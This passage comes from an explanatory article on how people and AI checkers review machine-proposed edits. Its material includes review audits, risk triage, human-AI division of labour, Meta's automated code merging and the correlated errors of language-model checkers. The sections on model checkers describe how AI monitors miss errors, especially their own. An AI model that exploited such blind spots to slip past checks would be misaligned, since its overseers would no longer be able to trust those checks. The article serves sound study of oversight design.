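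Other tests are too obvious. A reviewer can reject an edit full of nonsense words at a glance, without the thought needed to judge a plausible edit. Failing such a test is therefore strong evidence of inattention, but passing it shows very little. Stack Exchange replies that most ways of recognising a test involve opening the post and investigating it, which reviewers should be doing anyway. This is a fair defence of tests based on old posts, but not of nonsense edits.

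The audits have also frustrated some volunteers. In the discussion of the 2020 changes, several said they had stopped reviewing because of bad tests, and one called it insulting to be suspended from unpaid work over a test that nobody could pass. They asked for people to check the tests and for an easier way to appeal. A staff member preferred to leave disputes to the sites' public discussion pages because an appeals link would give moderators more work.

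The museum could avoid most of these complaints by telling volunteers about the tests in advance, having a person check each one, and using the scores to judge the queue rather than individuals. Volunteers would soon recognize a small set of carefully checked tests, though, so someone would have to keep writing new ones.

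## Should people review fewer proposals?

Triage sorts proposals by estimated risk so that people review only some of them. This shortens a reviewer's queue, whereas planted errors lengthen it. The hope is that a volunteer who would skim 1,000 mixed changes will carefully review the 100 riskiest.

On the earlier figures, the museum would lose time by reviewing all 10,000 of its better model's proposals at 2 minutes each, because only 100 are wrong. But suppose software could pick out 1,000 proposals that contain 82 of the 100 errors, perhaps because those proposals come from badly scanned obituaries. Reviewing only those would take 33 hours and save about 66, while reviewing the other 9,000 would take 300 hours and save about 14.

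This example assumes that software can identify which proposals are likely to be wrong, and that people review a short queue at least as well as a long one.

### Predicting rejections on Stack Overflow

*Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested the first assumption on edits proposed by people. On Stack Overflow, the Stack Exchange network's site for programmers, users with low reputation can only suggest changes to other people's posts, and each change normally needs two approval votes to take effect. Reviewers accepted 84.3% of the 3,888,805 suggestions in the study, which were made between 2011 and May 2023.

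The researchers trained a model on 100,000 edits from before 2023 to estimate the chance that reviewers would reject an edit. The model used 35 features, such as the size of the change and how often reviewers had accepted the same person's earlier edits. They then tested it on 20,236 edits from the first five months of 2023. A site can choose how high the estimated risk must be before an edit goes to reviewers. The first two columns below come from the study, and the others are calculated assuming that reviewers rejected the usual 15.7% of edits in the test period.

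| Edits sent to reviewers | Share of all rejected edits among them | Rejected edits per 100 sent | Rejected edits per 100 not sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83.5% | 95.5% | 18 | 4 |
| 52.3% | 80.8% | 24 | 6 |
| 30.3% | 63.2% | 33 | 8 |
| 14.6% | 41.7% | 45 | 11 |

With the setting in the second row, reviewers would see 523 of every 1,000 edits, including 127 of the 157 that reviewers had rejected. Picking 523 edits at random would have included about 82, so the model is useful. But about 6% of the edits that nobody had to review (30 of 477) would be ones that reviewers had rejected. That seems too many to accept automatically. Shanto and colleagues propose leaving low-risk edits in the ordinary queue, although they say a site could accept them after a waiting period if no reviewer steps in.

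The model predicts reviewers' decisions, and Shanto and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers sometimes reject good edits and accept marginal ones. Random mistakes only add noise to the results, but consistent ones are more dangerous. If reviewers habitually approve a certain kind of error, the model will learn from those approvals to rate similar edits as safe, and triage will skip them.

Rejected edits also differ in how much harm they would have done. In a sample of 690 rejected edits, about 36% made only minor formatting changes, while about 26% were incorrect or harmful. If the 30 missed edits had the same mix, about 8 would be incorrect or harmful, which is less than 2% of the edits that nobody had to review. But the study doesn't report which kinds the model missed, and a plausible wrong correction may be harder to spot than an unnecessary font change.

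The best predictor was the editor's own record, which is less useful when one machine drafts every proposal. The museum could instead keep a record for each newspaper or type of fact. Shanto and colleagues also tried three older language models, including GPT-4o, giving them the edits but not the editors' records. On a sample of 500 edits, half of them rejected, these models flagged 24% to 31% of the rejected edits, compared with 78% for the main model. Much of that gap arose because the main model flagged more edits overall. It also flagged about half of the accepted edits, while the language models flagged 9% to 24%.

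The study didn't test whether reviewers do better with a shorter queue, and they might have to do much better. The share of bad edits that people stop is the share sent to them multiplied by their catch rate. Reviewers who caught 80% of bad edits in the full queue would need to catch 99% of those in the shorter one to stop as many, while reviewers who caught only 50% would need to catch 62%. Triage therefore looks most promising where reviewers are overwhelmed. The prevalence effect would help only slightly here, since the share of bad edits in the queue rises from 16% to 24%.

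### Dividing the work between people and AI

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025; revised 2026) tested people on a fact-checking task. In the first stage, 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and could win another $20.

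Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%), but the two did well on different statements. When the AI's probability estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI.

So people gave the AI too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence. For instance, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely uncertain, yet they still overruled the AI too often.

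In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants tried several ways of dividing the work. The table adds the AI's own accuracy for comparison.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

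Agarwal and colleagues recommend the last arrangement. Compared with showing people the AI's estimate for every statement, it raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and cut the time people spent by 55%. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the work, because showing people the estimate in the uncertain cases made almost no difference.

The cut-offs of 33% and 69% are specific to these participants, who spent less than a minute on an average statement and mostly knew nothing about the subject. A curator who knows the painters would be worth consulting on more cases. The experiment also treated accepting a false statement and rejecting a true one as equally bad. At the upper cut-off, the AI would accept statements with a 31% chance of being false, which no museum would want in its database. But a museum can instead leave a record unchanged until better evidence turns up.

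The researchers then recalculated the results for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, assuming that people would respond to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's. The newer model alone was right 86.4% of the time. Letting people make every decision with its help would lower accuracy to 83.0%. The best division of work would send people 13.9% of statements and reach 86.7%, barely more than the model alone. The real figures are probably higher, because 12 of the 20 apparent model errors the researchers examined were due to wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

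### Merging code without a reviewer

Meta uses triage on a much larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has examined 535,290 code changes and merged 331,720 without waiting for a human reviewer. Fixed rules first exclude sensitive code. A risk score then estimates how likely the change is to cause a serious failure, and a language model reads the code. A change that fails any of these steps goes to a person.

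Developers reverted the changes that went through this system a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused serious failures one-fiftieth as often. But the system selects changes that look safe, so they should cause fewer problems even if nobody reviewed anything. In Meta's example, the risk score can flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause failures. Sorting alone would then make failures 13.5 times as common among flagged changes as among the rest. The revert figures are also weaker evidence because fewer people looked at the automatically merged code.

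Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random. Meta could learn more by sending a random share of the eligible changes to human reviewers anyway and counting how many the reviewers reject for good reason.

### Batches, caps and reversal

Meta also approves some changes in batches. If a program makes the same change in thousands of places, such as replacing an outdated command, people review the program once and the system then accepts its output. Wikipedia approves bots in a similar way. Meta doesn't approve a language model's changes this way, because the output can vary from one file to the next.

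The museum could use the same distinction. If 400 proposals all correct the spelling of one town, a volunteer can decide them together and check a few for exceptions, such as a painter whose surname is spelled like the town. She can't do this with 400 proposed birth years, since each depends on a different obituary.

Some systems cap how much a machine can propose or change. Meta sets a daily maximum of between 10 and 2,000 changes for each set of instructions it gives its coding agent. The agent's changes qualify only if those instructions have caused no serious failures in the past 60 days. The daily maximum is similar to the limits on Wikipedia's link task.

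A stricter kind of cap lets software propose only what it has good evidence for. *FlowExtract* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) describes software that converts maintenance flowcharts into a database and proposes a connection between two steps only when it finds an arrowhead. About 85% of its proposed connections were right, but it found only 55% of the real ones. The researchers argue that missing a connection is better than proposing a wrong one, because reviewers notice a gap more easily than a plausible mistake.

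That seems reasonable for a flowchart, where a box with no arrow looks unfinished, but the researchers didn't test it on reviewers. A painter's record can omit a second marriage and still look complete. In Skitka's flight simulator, students missed about 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce, so people don't reliably notice what a machine leaves out.

Another option is to publish changes at once and rely on people to undo the bad ones. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022), the study of 17 Wikipedias mentioned earlier, describes the trade-off. Publishing first rewards contributors immediately, but readers see bad content until somebody removes it, and some of it goes unnoticed. Reviewing first avoids this, but *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024) reports that editors and the Wikimedia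 Foundation both became less enthusiastic about the software that holds edits back.

Reversal works best for errors that people notice quickly and can undo completely, such as a link to the wrong article. It works less well for a wrong birth year, because few readers would recognise the error and other websites may copy it before anyone corrects the original.

### A second model as the checker

The museum could also have another model check every proposal. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, far more than the human testers did, so a model can outperform inattentive people. With knowledge edits, the main worry is that the checker will make the same mistakes as the proposer. If the first model mistakes the year the family moved for the painter's year of birth, a second model that reads the same obituary may do so too.

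Models share many of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

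Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each had to pick the better of two answers, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated and 1 that they always erred together. If two models have the same error rate e and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

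e + ρ × (1 − e).

If a model and its checker each have an error rate of 8%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the checker would miss about 60% of the model's errors, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Correlated errors also limit the benefit of adding more checkers. Hossain and colleagues created ten AI judges by giving each of five smaller models two kinds of prompt. The judges' errors had a correlation of only 0.21, yet the ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

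Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key. When a label is wrong, several good models will disagree with it and appear to share an error. For models that are wrong only 8% of the time, a few bad labels per hundred would inflate the overlap considerably.

Models seem to be particularly poor at checking their own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, every model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models, even though it wasn't told whose answer it was checking. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues compared 37 models and found that checking helped most when the checker came from a different family of models. The more alike the two models' answers were, the less checking helped. It also helped more in mathematics and logic than in other subjects, so it may be less useful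 to a museum that wants to check facts.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that a Claude model had produced. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Because the errors were planted, the experiment didn't measure how well either model finds the mistakes that Claude makes naturally.

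Better proposers may also make the checker's job harder. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models make fewer of the obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, that make a wrong answer easy to reject.

Changing what the checker sees may help more than changing the model. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that the same model can catch its own errors if it has a narrower task or new evidence, although a blind spot can remain if nobody examines the affected claim. The museum could ask the checker to find the painter in a parish register without showing it the obituary or the proposed date. If the register gives 1847, the disagreement is a good reason to involve the volunteer.

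### Finding the errors that triage hides

The main objection to triage is that it lets confident errors through. If the model gives the wrong birth year for a painter with high confidence, the proposal goes into the database without review. A second model may not catch the error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by a specialised grading model.

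Triage also leaves reviewers with only the hard cases. Agarwal and colleagues predicted that people would get about 64% of the uncertain statements right without the AI's estimate. Halving the queue may also cut review time by less than half, because the remaining proposals are harder. The experiment gave each participant only eight statements under each arrangement, too few to show how people would cope with doubtful cases all day.

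The museum can at least measure what triage misses by checking a random sample of the proposals it accepts automatically. Suppose the volunteer checks 300 of the 9,000 low-risk proposals, which takes 10 hours, and an expert confirms her decisions. If an update has raised the proposals' error rate to 5%, the sample will contain about 15 errors, which clearly signals a problem. If the sample contains none, the museum can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

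A sample this small can't confirm that the rate is as low as the 0.2% assumed at the start. That would take about 1,500 checks with no errors, or 50 hours of work, which is more than the volunteer would spend on the whole risky queue. The museum could build up such a sample over several months. Where one error could do serious harm, as with a drug dose, an organisation would do better to have people review every proposal of that kind, even when the model's confidence is high.

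The software should mix the sampled proposals into the ordinary queue without marking them, since a volunteer who knows that the model rated a change as safe will probably skim it. The museum should also retrain the triage software on the results. Otherwise the software will learn only from proposals it rated as risky, and nothing will correct it when it wrongly rates a proposal as safe.
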